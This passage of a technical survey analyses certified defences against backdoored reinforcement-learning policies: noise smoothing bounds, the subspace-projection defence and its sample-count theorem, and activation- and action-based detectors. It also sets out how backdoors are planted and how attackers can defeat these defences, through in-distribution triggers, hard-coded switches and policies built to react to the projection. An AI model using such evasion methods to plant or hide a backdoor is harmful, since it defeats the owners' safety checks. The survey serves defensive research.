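Few policies come with a usefully small L, but an owner can give any policy one by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every number in its observations. A trigger of size r then only shifts the distribution of noisy observations, and for small r the shifted distribution largely overlaps the original. The action probabilities therefore change by at most √(2/π) × r/σ in total. This gives the noisy policy L = √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ, even if the underlying network contains a backdoor. To get L = 0.5, the owner needs σ of about 1.6.

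Randomized smoothing, which produced the certified radii for image classifiers, gives a more precise statement. If an event has probability p under the noise, then after a shift of length B it still has probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The certified radius of a two-class classifier, σΦ⁻¹(p), is the value of B at which this falls to ½.

The classifier proof compares two Gaussian distributions of the same shape, and an attacker who reacts to history breaks this condition. For example, the attacker could push the second observation up if the first noise value was positive and down if it was negative. The distribution of the combined noise over both steps then splits into two halves that move in opposite directions. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) prove in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the formula still holds. B is now the attacker's budget for the whole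 episode, the square root of the summed squared sizes of all perturbations, and the event can be any outcome of the episode, such as winning a game.

Kumar and colleagues' proof first removes the attacker's randomness, since some fixed set of choices must be at least as harmful as the average. It then shows that, in the worst environment, no strategy does more harm than spending the entire budget B on one number in the first observation. This attack simply shifts that number, so the original formula applies. If a noisy policy wins 95% of its games, it still wins at least 74% against an attacker with B = σ and at least 36% with B = 2σ. Kumar and colleagues also construct an environment and a policy that reach the bound exactly, so only further assumptions about the game could improve it.

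A trigger of size r on each of H steps uses a budget of r√H. The possible damage therefore grows with the square root of the number of steps, and this also leads to a better bound on the discounted return. The reward at step t depends on t + 1 noisy observations at most, so the triggers can lower its average by no more than r√(t+1)/(σ√(2π)). Weighting this by γᵗ and summing over all steps gives

loss of return ≤ Lr / [2(1−γ)^(3/2)], with L = √(2/π)/σ.

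The table compares the bounds for L = 0.5 and r = 0.1.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible return | 10 | 100 |
| Lr/(1−γ)² | 5 | 500 |
| Best bound from L and r alone | 2.0 | 72 |
| Bound with Gaussian noise | 0.8 | 25 |

Noise protects against triggers better than its Lipschitz constant alone implies, because a small shift hardly changes the probability of very unlikely actions. In the worst case for a general Lipschitz policy, a trigger raises the probability of an unsafe action from 0 to 2.5%. With the noise used here, the same trigger could raise a probability of 0.1% only to about 0.12%.

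### Certificates in practice

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on two Atari games and two simple control tasks. On the control task Cartpole and a one-point version of Pong, which lasts about 100 steps, the smoothed policy's guaranteed score was higher than the score an unprotected policy actually achieved under attack. The guarantees were poor for full games of Pong, as expected from the √H in the budget.

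*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) limits each perturbation separately to size ε. Its percentile bound has the same form, with ε√H in place of B. If ε√H = σ, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of returns without an attack. The paper derives the bound for a fixed sequence of perturbations, but Kumar and colleagues' theorem extends it to attackers who react to history.

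They also certify single actions. Many game-playing agents estimate a value for each action and take the highest. CROP averages these values over noisy copies of the observation and rescales them to lie between 0 and 1. If the best action has value v₁ and the runner-up v₂, the agent's choice cannot change within the radius

(σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(v₁) − Φ⁻¹(v₂)].

Values of 0.9 and 0.6 give a radius of 0.51σ, while 0.52 and 0.50 give only 0.025σ. Close values are common in games where a single move rarely decides the outcome. In Pong, the radius rose and fell periodically during play.

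When the trigger exceeds the radius at some steps, CROP can search every sequence of actions the attacker could cause and find the lowest return. For some policies, this minimum matched the return under an actual attack over a wide range of ε, so the certificate could not have been higher. The search requires a deterministic environment, and the number of sequences can grow very quickly.

How much noise a policy tolerates depends heavily on the game. Wu and colleagues used noise with σ up to 1 on Freeway, but found 0.01 to 0.03 suitable for most policies on Pong. With σ = 0.03 and γ = 0.99, the bound on discounted return is informative only for triggers smaller than 0.0075.

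Later work has improved the certificates mostly without proving a smaller worst-case loss. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) certifies the average return directly by convex optimisation. It reports higher guarantees than earlier methods, as well as guarantees for other measures of trigger size. The formula of Kumar and colleagues is already exact for its setting, so the higher guarantees there probably come from how the methods use a limited number of test episodes. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, Kumar and colleagues' method has to lower each estimated probability by about 0.014 before applying the formula.

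In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) keep the same certificate but change the training so that the agent's preferred action stands out more clearly under noise. The resulting policies had up to twice the certified return of policies trained with noise alone. This method is of little use to someone who has downloaded a policy and cannot retrain it. They can still add noise and compute a certificate, but a policy trained without such noise will usually perform worse with it.

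*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends the method of Mu and colleagues to owners who also care about how much the return varies. It certifies a lower bound on, roughly, the average return minus a multiple of its variance. Training a policy to avoid risk generally raised its certified bounds, especially for large perturbations, but too much caution lowered them again.

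All of these guarantees are far too weak for a visible patch. The small patch that Kiourti and colleagues used can change a greyscale frame by a distance of up to 3 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. Showing it in every frame of a 100-step game uses a budget of 30. For a policy that wins 95% of its games under noise, guaranteeing that it still wins half of them would require σ of at least 18, and noise that strong would completely hide the picture.

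## The projection defence and its performance bound

Bounds that depend on a trigger's size are too weak for a visible patch, so Bharti and colleagues restrict the trigger's direction instead. They assume that a trigger changes the observation only in directions in which clean states hardly vary. An owner can then discard those directions before the policy receives the observation, which removes the trigger, however large it is. The owner does not have to retrain the policy or inspect its weights, but needs to run it for a while in an environment certain to be free of triggers. For a downloaded driving policy, this could mean a few days of test drives on an enclosed site.

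### The policy and its trigger function

The attacker starts from an optimal policy π* and prepares a pair (π†, f), where π† is the backdoored policy and f is the trigger function. Let T be the support of π*'s occupancy distribution, which is roughly the set of states that π* can reach in clean operation. π† behaves exactly like π* on T and may do anything elsewhere, subject to a limit on how abruptly it changes. Its clean return therefore equals V*, the best possible return, and clean testing cannot distinguish π† from π*.

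The trigger function f takes all the states so far, s₀ to sₜ, and outputs a change to the current observation. This change can be zero, so the attacker can wait for the most damaging moment. At each step, the agent observes sₜ† = sₜ + f(s₀, …, sₜ) and draws its action from π†(sₜ†). As before, the reward and the next state depend on that action and the true state sₜ.

The theorem does not depend on the policy being exactly optimal, and few real policies are. Its proof uses only the clean return of π†, so for a suboptimal policy the theorem bounds the loss relative to that policy's own clean performance.

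### The safe subspace and the assumptions

A state is a list of D numbers. Bharti and colleagues assume that each number averages zero under the occupancy distribution of π*, which an owner can arrange by subtracting the averages. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the clean states, with eigenvectors u₁, …, u_D in order of decreasing variance and eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_D. The safe subspace E contains every linear combination of the first d eigenvectors, and E⊥ contains every linear combination of the rest.

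The theorem makes three assumptions. One is that the clean states stay within some fixed distance of E and have a sub-Gaussian distribution, which means that in every direction, large deviations are about as rare as in a normal distribution. The parameter K measures how heavy the tails are compared with the standard deviation in the same direction. The fixed distance leaves room outside T where an attacker can hide behaviour, but it does not appear in the final bound.

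The policy must also have a Lipschitz constant L, because discarding directions to remove the trigger also moves clean observations a little. A clean observation may end up just outside T, where the attacker has chosen the actions, and L limits how much those actions can differ from the policy's action at the original observation.

The bound assumes that the attacker always keeps f in E⊥ and keeps the average length of the observed state sₜ† at or below B at every step, whatever policy the agent follows. A single trigger can be much longer than B if the attacker uses it rarely enough. The restriction to E⊥ is plausible because backdoors in classifiers are easiest to plant along directions of low variance, but an attacker doesn't have to follow it.

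This assumption is stronger when d is larger, because E⊥ then has fewer dimensions and the owner rules out more triggers in advance.

### The algorithm

The owner first runs π† for n clean episodes and takes one state from each. Stopping at step t with probability (1−γ)γᵗ gives a state from the occupancy distribution, and using separate episodes keeps the samples independent. The owner then computes the sample covariance matrix

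Σₙ = (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼsⱼᵀ

and keeps the d eigenvectors û₁, …, û_d with the largest eigenvalues. These span the estimated safe subspace Eₙ. During deployment, the owner replaces every observation s with its projection

Proj(s) = (û₁·s)û₁ + … + (û_d·s)û_d

and gives the result to π†. The policy itself stays as it was.

For the robot with two sensors that always agree, E is the line on which both readings are equal, and the projection replaces each reading with the average of the two. If the true readings are (1, 1), a trigger that adds 0.6 to the first and subtracts 0.6 from the second produces (1.6, 0.4), which the projection turns back into (1, 1). A trigger that adds 0.6 to both readings would produce (1.6, 1.6), which the projection would leave unchanged.

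### The theorem

Let V(projected, f) be the return of the projected policy when the attacker uses the trigger function f, and let g = λ_d − λ_{d+1} be the eigengap, the difference between the smallest variance that E keeps and the largest that it discards. Choose an acceptable error ε and a failure probability δ. Theorem 4 of Bharti and colleagues requires

n ≥ C × d B² L² K⁴ ‖Σ‖² / [g² (1−γ)⁴ ε²] × (D + log(2/δ))

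clean samples, where ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance λ₁ and C is a constant whose value they do not give. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of samples, it then holds that

V* − V(projected, f) ≤ L/(1−γ)² × √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε.

The term with the square root is the approximation error. It comes from the variance the projection discards, and more samples do not reduce it. The estimation error ε comes from using Eₙ in place of E and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

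The trigger's size affects only the number of clean samples required, through B. With enough clean data, the guarantee is the same for a bright patch as for a faint one. This is the main advantage over the bounds for Lipschitz policies and for added noise.

The abstract of Bharti and colleagues' published paper gives the sample count as O(D/((1−γ)⁴ε²)). This leaves out d, B², L², K⁴, the squared ratio of ‖Σ‖ to g, and the logarithm. Some of these factors can be very large. If the largest variance is 100 times the eigengap, the squared ratio alone multiplies the count by 10,000. If E keeps most of the D dimensions, the factor d makes the count grow with the square of D.

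### How the proof works

The proof compares the clean policy with the protected one by way of two intermediate cases. Write π_E for the policy that projects onto the true safe subspace and πₙ for the one that projects onto the estimate. The total loss is then the sum of three differences:

[V(π†) − V(π_E)] + [V(π_E) − V(π_E, f)] + [V(π_E, f) − V(πₙ, f)].

The middle difference, between π_E with and without triggers, is zero. Projection is linear, so projecting s + f gives the projection of s plus the projection of f, and the projection of f is zero because f lies in E⊥. At every step, π_E therefore receives the same input as it would without an attack and draws its action from the same probabilities. This holds for any history and any trigger size.

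The performance gap between π† and π_E is the loss from discarding directions in a clean environment. By the performance difference lemma, this loss is 1/(1−γ) times the average loss from the changed actions over the states that π† visits. At a state s, the action probabilities change by at most L times the length of the discarded part of s, and each unit of change adds at most 1/(1−γ) to the loss at s. The average squared length of the discarded part is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, since each eigenvalue is the average square of the state's component along its eigenvector. The average length is at most the square root of the average squared length, which gives the approximation error in the theorem.

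Suppose L = 1 and the discarded variance totals 0.0001, so its square root is 0.01. At γ = 0.9, the approximation error is 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the largest possible return is 10. At γ = 0.99, the error is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, which equals the largest possible return, so the bound is vacuous. Shifting all rewards down by ½, as for the Lipschitz bound, halves the errors to 0.5 and 50. Without that shift, the owner could reduce the error at γ = 0.99 to 1 only by choosing d so that the discarded variance is at most 0.00000001. For a given error, the variance the owner can discard is proportional to the fourth power of 1−γ.

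The remaining difference, between π_E and πₙ under attack, is the cost of estimating the subspace. Here the proof needs the version of the performance difference lemma for policies that depend on history, because f does. The two policies see different projections of the same observation, and these differ by at most the observation's length times ‖Proj_E − Proj_{Eₙ}‖. That norm measures the tilt between the two subspaces. If the estimate is tilted, part of the trigger gets through. Since the observation's average length is at most B, the loss is at most

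BL/(1−γ)² × ‖Proj_E − Proj_{Eₙ}‖.

With B = L = 1 and γ = 0.99, keeping this below 1 requires a tilt of less than 0.0001, or about 0.006 degrees. The sample count contains the factor (1−γ)⁴ because the tilt must be below a multiple of (1−γ)²ε and sampling error falls as 1/√n.

### Why the eigengap matters

To bound the tilt, Bharti and colleagues rely on a result of Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*. The original theorem, from 1970, requires a gap between the eigenvalues of the true matrix and those of the estimated one, which an analyst cannot guarantee in advance. The variant needs only a gap in the true matrix. In the form that the proof uses, it says that the square root of the summed squared sines of the d angles between E and Eₙ is at most

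2√d × ‖Σₙ − Σ‖ / g.

An example from Yu and colleagues shows why g has to be in the denominator. Suppose the true variances are 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so g = 2. If the estimates are just under 2 and exactly 2, respectively, the axis with the largest estimated variance is perpendicular to the correct one. Each estimate is off by about 1, so an error of about half the eigengap can make the estimated subspace completely wrong, even if both variances are large.

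Finally, the proof uses a standard result on sub-Gaussian data. With probability at least 1 − δ and for large n, the error ‖Σₙ − Σ‖ is at most a constant times K²‖Σ‖√((D + log(2/δ))/n). Substituting this bound into the bound on the tilt and solving for n gives the theorem's sample count.

The factor d in that count comes from adding up all d angles, although the proof needs only the largest. The 2025 paper *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* states the same inequality for the largest angle alone, without √d. Using that version removes d from the theorem and makes the count proportional to D, as in the abstract.

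The eigengap also complicates the choice of d. With variances of 1, 0.5, 0.01 and 0.0001, L = 1 and γ = 0.9, keeping two directions (d = 2) discards a variance of 0.0101 and gives an approximation error of 10.05, more than the largest possible return. Keeping three reduces the error to 1, but the eigengap falls from 0.49 to 0.0099, and Theorem 4 then requires about 3,700 times as many samples.

### Boxing and Breakout

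Bharti and colleagues tested the defence on two Atari games, using backdoored policies they had trained themselves. They ran four independent trials for each setting and averaged the return over five episodes in each trial.

In the boxing game, the policy reads the console's memory instead of the screen. A state consists of eight bytes from each of the last four time steps, so D = 32. One byte is always zero in clean play, and the trigger sets it to 255. When the trigger is present, the agent walks up to its opponent and takes punches without fighting back.

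The training scheme came from Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*. They trained a boxing agent with γ = 0.99 in ten copies of the game at once, two of which contained the trigger and reversed the sign of every reward. The agent's average return was 52.22 in clean games and −62.69 in triggered ones. Their trigger added 100 to every byte (starting again from zero after 255), which also changed the bytes that the game uses. Bharti and colleagues moved the trigger to an unused byte so that it fit their assumption exactly. Their experiment therefore tests the projection and the estimation of E, but not whether attackers would choose such triggers.

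For Breakout, the state is a stack of four screen images, with D = 28,224. The trigger is a 6-by-6-pixel square in the top left of the playing area, and it makes the paddle stay still. Bharti and colleagues planted the backdoor using Kiourti and colleagues' method.

The defence kept every eigenvector whose sample variance was at least 10⁻¹⁰, which gave d = 24 for boxing and about 20,000 for Breakout. The number of clean samples ranged from 1 to 24 in boxing and from 2,048 to 36,864 in Breakout. In both games, the protected policy's return under attack rose with the number of samples until it matched the unprotected policy's clean return. Samples from the same episode are correlated, but they also worked if the owner took about twice as many.

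The defence needs at least as many samples as the number of directions it has to find, because a covariance matrix computed from n samples has at most n non-zero eigenvalues. The owner therefore needs at least 24 samples to find 24 directions and at least 20,000 to find 20,000. With fewer samples, the projection also discards directions that the policy may need. The largest sample sizes in the two experiments are close to these limits.

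Bharti and colleagues also varied d, using 40 samples for boxing and 32,768 for Breakout. The return under attack fell when d was too small, because the projection then removes information that the policy relies on, and when d was too large, because the projection then includes directions from E⊥ and keeps part of the trigger. In boxing, E⊥ has eight dimensions. If the owner adds one of them at random, the projection keeps an eighth of the trigger's squared length on average, so a trigger of length 255 is reduced to a length of about 90.

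The theorem assumes the right d is known, but in practice the owner has to estimate it. Bharti and colleagues looked for the first sharp drop in the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix, and this drop was easy to see in both games. The method depends on a clear boundary between the directions that clean play uses and those it does not.

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) repeated the Breakout result in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, using 32,768 samples and 20,000 dimensions. The defence neutralised a white-square trigger in the corner of the screen but failed against a trigger made to look like part of the game. The run took several days, longer than training the agent had taken. Computing the eigenvectors takes on the order of D³ operations, about 2 × 10¹³ for Breakout, and each projection takes on the order of D², about 800 million.

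*Plan2Cleanse* uses the projection as a baseline on poisoned versions of Pong and Breakout. The projected policies had the same average scores with the trigger as without it, 0.973 in Pong and 21.46 in Breakout. The proof implies this result when the trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions, because the policy then receives identical inputs in both cases.

### The samples that the theorem demands

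The experiments used far fewer samples than Theorem 4 requires. For comparison, let γ = 0.99, ε = 1, δ = 0.05 and C = K = B = L = 1, and let the eigengap equal ‖Σ‖, its largest possible value.

| | Boxing | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in a state (D) | 32 | 28,224 |
| Directions kept (d) | 24 | about 20,000 |
| Clean samples in the experiments | up to 40 | 32,768 in the test of d |
| Samples by the abstract's formula | 3.2 × 10⁹ | 2.8 × 10¹² |
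| Samples by Theorem 4 | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ |

For Breakout, the theorem requires about 1.7 trillion times as many samples as the experiment used. At γ = 0.9 with the same ε, it still requires about 170 million times as many.

These constants are optimistic. A white square of 6 by 6 pixels on a single black frame has length 6 when brightness runs from 0 to 1. If the attacker shows it at every step, B is at least 6 and the count is 36 times larger. A small eigengap could raise the count much more. With a largest variance of 1 and an eigengap of 10⁻¹⁰, Bharti and colleagues' cutoff for the eigenvalues, the count would be 10²⁰ times larger.

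The approximation error is less of a problem in Breakout. The projection discards about 8,200 directions, each with a variance below 10⁻¹⁰, so their total variance is below 8.2 × 10⁻⁷. If the true variances are as small as the sample ones, the approximation error at γ = 0.99 is at most about 9L, where the maximum possible return is 100. This bound is informative for L = 1, but not for the values of 12 or more that small adversarial perturbations imply for some Atari policies.

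A better statistical analysis can lower the sample count. Dropping the unnecessary factor d reduces it by a factor of 20,000 in Breakout. The dimension D also often overstates the number of samples needed. *Asymptotically Efficient Estimation of Smooth Functionals of Covariance Operators* (2017) cites a result that, for normally distributed data, the relative error in estimating a covariance matrix depends on the matrix's effective rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. The effective rank never exceeds D and is much smaller if the eigenvalues fall quickly. Neither change removes the factor 1/(1−γ)⁴, which is 100 million at γ = 0.99.

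Far fewer clean samples than Theorem 4 requires were also enough in another field. In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) protected programs that control mobile-phone networks, some of which may be programs an operator buys from outside suppliers. A state contains eight measurements, such as signal strength and error rate, over 20 time steps, so D = 160, and they kept 20 directions. They confined the triggers to E⊥ and planted backdoors in four ways. The projection restored all the lost return, even when they estimated the subspace from only eight clean samples. With the constants used above, Theorem 4 would require about 3.3 × 10¹¹ samples.

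Eight samples cannot determine 20 directions, so this result cannot be due to a good estimate of the subspace. The task is also unusually easy, because one of the program's two actions maintains the quality of service and the other degrades it, so a policy that ignored its observations could still do well. The experiment shows that the projection removes such triggers, but it hardly tests whether the projection keeps the information that a more demanding policy would need.

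The approximation error is very large here too. Uddin and colleagues report that the discarded variance falls from 42.5 with four directions to 0.69 with 80. At γ = 0.99, even the smaller figure gives an approximation error of about 8,300L. The bound would fall below 100 only if L were less than 0.012. The policy could then switch completely from one action to the other only between observations at least 166 apart, while a typical observation in this dataset has a length of about 13.

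### When clean states fill only a subspace

The defence can work with few samples because clean states in these games lie almost entirely in a lower-dimensional subspace, though the theorem does not use this property. Suppose that they lie entirely in a d-dimensional subspace E, and that the owner keeps every direction found in the samples. The estimated subspace then lies in E, so the projection removes every trigger in E⊥. The projection changes a clean state only if that state is not a linear combination of the samples, so the policy can go wrong only at those states.

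A counting argument limits how often this happens. Among n + 1 independent samples, at most d can fail to be combinations of the others, because any that fail are linearly independent. Each sample is equally likely to be one of them, so a new clean state falls outside the estimated subspace with probability at most d/(n + 1). By the performance difference lemma, the loss of return, averaged over the owner's possible samples, is then at most

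d / [(n + 1)(1−γ)²].

This bound contains no Lipschitz constant, eigengap or trigger size. At γ = 0.99, limiting the average loss to 1 takes about 240,000 samples for Boxing and 200 million for Breakout. The Breakout figure is far below the 5.6 × 10¹⁶ samples the theorem requires, so most of that requirement comes from the theorem's method of proof and the less favourable cases it covers. The Breakout figure is still about 6,000 times the number of samples used in the experiment.

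No argument that uses only d and γ can close much of this remaining gap. If nearly every direction appears in only one of every n clean states, then n samples miss about 37% of those directions, and an attacker can make the policy fail in the states that contain them. A direction that appears in one of every 100,000 clean states has a 72% chance of being absent from 32,768 samples. Twenty test episodes per setting are too few to show whether Breakout has many such rare states.

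## Testing the assumptions of the projection bound

The projection removes a trigger of any size if it lies in E⊥, but an attacker does not have to put it there. The bound also relies on assumptions about the policy and the clean samples, and the owner can check some of these assumptions before deployment.

### Triggers that look like ordinary play

Vyas and colleagues defeated the projection in Breakout by using a missing tile in the wall of bricks as the trigger. They call such triggers in-distribution because they consist of normal parts of the environment, though in an arrangement that almost never arises by itself. Gaps in the wall are normal in Breakout, but the game's mechanics make this one practically impossible.

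They planted the backdoor as Kiourti and colleagues did, changing only the trigger. Projection did not improve the policy's score when the tile was missing. Keeping more than 25,000 directions helped slightly, but they found no sign of further improvement up to 28,000, the most they tried.

The failure occurs because E is a subspace. If clean play includes two screens that differ only in one tile, and E contains both, then E also contains the difference between them. That difference is exactly the change the trigger makes, so the projection does not remove it.

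A subspace also contains combinations of clean states that never occur. Suppose a machine has two warning lights that never come on together. The clean observations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) vary in both directions, so E is the whole plane, including (1, 1). An attacker can use both lights at once as the trigger. The policy can behave perfectly on every clean observation and still do anything at (1, 1).

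*TooBadRL* (2025) reports a similar failure in four simulated control tasks, where the projection reduced the effect of optimised triggers by less than 6%. States in such tasks are typically short lists of positions and speeds that constantly change, so the projection can discard little.

### How much of a trigger survives

Uddin and colleagues measure how well a trigger fits the assumption by dividing the length of its component in E⊥ by its total length. They call this ratio, η, the energy fraction, although energy normally refers to squared length. The projection leaves √(1 − η²) of the trigger's length, by Pythagoras' theorem.

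Their triggers imitate a worsening radio connection, with lower bit rates and more errors. In the main tests, they removed the part of this change that lay in E, both when training the backdoored programs and when attacking them. The attacks reduced the average return from about 0.17 to between −3.8 and −4.8, and the projection restored it. But removing that part guarantees η = 1, so the full recovery confirms the algebra in the proof of Theorem 4. It does not show that an attacker who degraded these measurements would produce a trigger in E⊥.

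Uddin and colleagues then repeated the attacks with the whole change left in place, using four published methods of planting backdoors.

| Method | Energy fraction | Trigger length left after projection | Lost return recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 17% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 74% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 89% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 93% | 0.0% |

They conclude that the energy fraction alone predicts recovery. Four backdoors in four different policies are too few to establish this, and the surviving part of a trigger matters only if the policy responds to it. With the same number of samples and directions, the recovery for SleeperNets was 22.1% in one of their comparisons and 7.5% in another. An owner also cannot calculate the energy fraction of an unknown trigger.

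The theorem can be extended to triggers that lie partly in E. If a trigger's projection onto E has length at most m, it adds at most Lm/(1−γ)² to the loss, as in the bound for Lipschitz policies. With L = 1, γ = 0.99 and a trigger of length 1, BadRL's energy fraction makes this term about 1,700, although the return can't exceed 100. Keeping the term below 1 would require an energy fraction of at least 99.9999995%. The bound therefore falls far short of guaranteeing BadRL's full recovery.

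The length of the part that the projection discards can also indicate that a trigger is present. As a detector, it had an AUC of at least 0.98 for triggers in E⊥, but only 0.52 to 0.62 for the unrestricted versions of SleeperNets, Q-Incept and TrojDRL. For TrojDRL, the discarded part was often shorter with the trigger than without it.

An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, can learn a curved set of clean states instead of a flat subspace. Uddin and colleagues trained one on only clean data, and it recovered 95 to 100% of the lost return for all four unrestricted triggers. However, the task is so easy that an autoencoder could have done just as well by outputting the same clean observation every time.

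### A policy that reacts to the projection

Bharti and colleagues consider a finite Lipschitz constant reasonable because people usually train neural-network policies by gradient descent. But the attacker supplies the policy and may have built it differently. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) tested "hard-coded" backdoors, in which a program runs an honest policy until it detects the trigger and then switches to a harmful one. Because the switch is abrupt, it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

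An attacker who expects the projection could use it as the trigger. Suppose every clean state has a component of either +0.01 or −0.01 in a direction that the projection discards. The attacker writes a policy that acts well when this component is at least 0.01 in size and badly when it is zero. The policy passes every ordinary test, but once the owner adds the projection, it fails at every step without any attack. The policy's L must be at least 2/0.01 = 200, so the approximation error is at least 2/(1−γ)², and the theorem correctly gives no guarantee.

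The owner can detect this by running the projected policy in the clean environment before deployment. The same test can replace much of the theorem. A trigger perpendicular to the estimated subspace Eₙ has no effect on the projected policy, so its return under attack equals its clean return. This argument needs no Lipschitz constant or eigengap. If clean states lie entirely in E and the owner keeps only directions found in clean samples, it applies to every trigger in E⊥.

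The test takes about 600 independent episodes at γ = 0.99, where returns range from 0 to 100. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, then gives the owner 95% confidence that the true return is at most 5 below the measured average. The owner has to choose the subspace before running these episodes.

The clean return of a projected policy can be poor. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applied the projection to backdoored policies for three Atari games and averaged the scores over 1,000 rounds.

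| Game | Clean, original → projected | With trigger, original → projected |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 → 212 | 33 → 221 |
| Space Invaders | 722 → 282 | 114 → 429 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 → 902 | 141 → 825 |

In Breakout, the projected policy scored about the same with and without the trigger, so the projection itself probably caused most of the loss. In Space Invaders, the projected policy scored much higher with the trigger. That should not happen if the trigger lies in the discarded directions, so the projection probably did not remove all of the trigger.

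The projection also slowed the policies down. Estimating the subspace took 0.93 hours, and playing 1,000 episodes then took 1.29 hours instead of 14 minutes. This is still far less than the several days that Vyas and colleagues reported.

### Where the clean samples come from

Too few independent samples may explain the low clean scores. In their timing test, Yu and colleagues estimated the subspace from ten episodes of at most 2,000 steps each. If they also used ten episodes for the score comparison, they had at most 20,000 states from ten games. Bharti and colleagues needed about 20,000 directions for Breakout and took each of their 32,768 samples from a separate game.

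Recording more frames from the same few games does not fully make up for this. A situation that arises in one game in ten has a 35% chance of being absent from all ten recorded games, however many frames the owner takes from them. Bharti and colleagues observed success with correlated samples in two games, but the proof doesn't cover such samples.

Rare situations are also a problem for the assumption that clean states have a sub-Gaussian distribution. If a pixel is bright in one of every 10,000 states and dark in the rest, the sub-Gaussian parameter K must be at least about 33. The theorem's sample count contains K⁴, which is then more than a million.

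The clean environment must contain no triggers. If a white square of length 6 appears in one of 32,768 samples, the sample variance along the trigger's direction is about 0.001, ten million times the cutoff Bharti and colleagues used. The projection would therefore keep that direction and let the trigger through.

Uddin and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem by estimating 20 directions from samples of which 10% were contaminated. With unrestricted triggers, recovery fell from 99.9% to zero for BadRL but rose from zero to 33% for Q-Incept. With triggers in E⊥, recovery stayed at 100%, even though the 20 angles between the clean and contaminated subspaces averaged about 79°. If every angle were 79°, the contaminated projection would keep only about 4% of the squared length of a clean state in E. The full recovery is probably another result of the task being easy.

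An owner who collects samples in a simulator has to trust its supplier too. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) studies backdoors planted through the simulator and proves that every optimal policy in the altered training process responds to the trigger as the attacker intends. Samples from an uncompromised environment can still cover too few conditions. If a car is tested only in summer, its samples may include no snow, and the projection would later discard the unfamiliar features of a snowy road as if they were a trigger.

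The assumption that the backdoored policy is optimal in clean operation matters less, since the proof does not need it. But a policy can have an almost perfect clean return and still misbehave in a real situation that rarely occurs. An attacker who can cause that situation can trigger the misbehavior without falsifying any observations, so the projection has nothing to remove.

### When the spectrum has no clear gap

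Bharti and colleagues could choose d by looking for a sharp drop in the eigenvalues. There is less reason to expect one in the radio data. Uddin and colleagues standardised all 160 measurements, so the total variance is about 160, and the first four directions account for all but 42.5 of it. The largest variance is therefore at least 29. The next 16 directions together account for at most 42.5, so the twentieth has a variance of at most 2.7, and the eigengap at d = 20 cannot exceed that.

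The largest variance is thus at least 11 times the eigengap. The number of samples that Theorem 4 requires grows with the square of this ratio, so it is at least 120 times what it would be with the largest possible gap. Without a sharp drop in variance, the choice of d is also partly arbitrary, and d determines which triggers the theorem covers.

### Detecting unusual activations

Vyas and colleagues propose monitoring the policy's neurons instead of filtering its observations. They tested this in LavaWorld, a game in which an agent crosses a grid while avoiding lava, but not on the missing tile in Breakout. The trigger, a cross of lava squares, made the backdoored agent walk into the lava. Without the trigger, the backdoored agent and one without a backdoor both succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 episodes.

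Their detector records the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and finds each neuron's normal range, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. It then flags an episode if too many activations fall outside these ranges. The best version detected 92% of episodes with a trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of those without one.

They chose this version after comparing nine sets of ranges at 80 thresholds each. An owner without triggered episodes could not make that comparison, although most of the nine sets had an AUC above 0.95. The rates also apply to whole episodes, so they do not show whether an alarm would come in time to stop the agent. If only one episode in 1,000 contained a trigger, about 97% of the alarms would be false.

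### Detecting unusual actions

PolicyGuard flags individual steps using only the states and actions. Guo and Huang fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance for each prediction, to 20,000 clean episodes. A network first turns each step and the history before it into a list of numbers, which the Gaussian process compares with a set of learned reference points. The variance is usually high for inputs unlike the clean data, so PolicyGuard treats steps with high variance as suspicious.

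PolicyGuard's average AUC was 0.86, both for patches on Atari screens and for triggers made of an opponent's actions, which the projection does not address. For hard-coded backdoors it was 0.87 and 0.88, while several older detectors did no better than guessing. Against Q-Incept in Pong and Breakout, it found 75 to 80% of triggered steps but also flagged about 10% of clean ones.

Guo and Huang also tried to evade their own detector in two competitive games by training backdoors whose actions looked normal to the Gaussian process. The backdoor worked only when they poisoned more than 40% of the data. Above that level, clean performance dropped and the variance rose well above normal. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one way of adapting the attack.

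The paper presents a theorem that triggered steps have a higher expected variance than clean ones. The theorem assumes that triggered steps lie farther from the reference points, but this is much of what an owner would want to find out. The proof then relies on the false claim that a step farther from every reference point must have a higher variance.

In one counterexample, the similarity of two points is exp(−distance²/2), and the model is given the exact values at reference points (0, 0) and (0.5, 0). A clean step at (0.25, 1) is 1.03 away from both and has a variance of 0.63. A triggered step at (−1.1, 0) is farther from both, at distances of 1.1 and 1.6, but its variance is only 0.51 because it lies on the same line as the reference points, so the model can extrapolate to it. Even a correct version of the theorem would not limit how many triggered steps the detector misses or how much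 those steps reduce the return.

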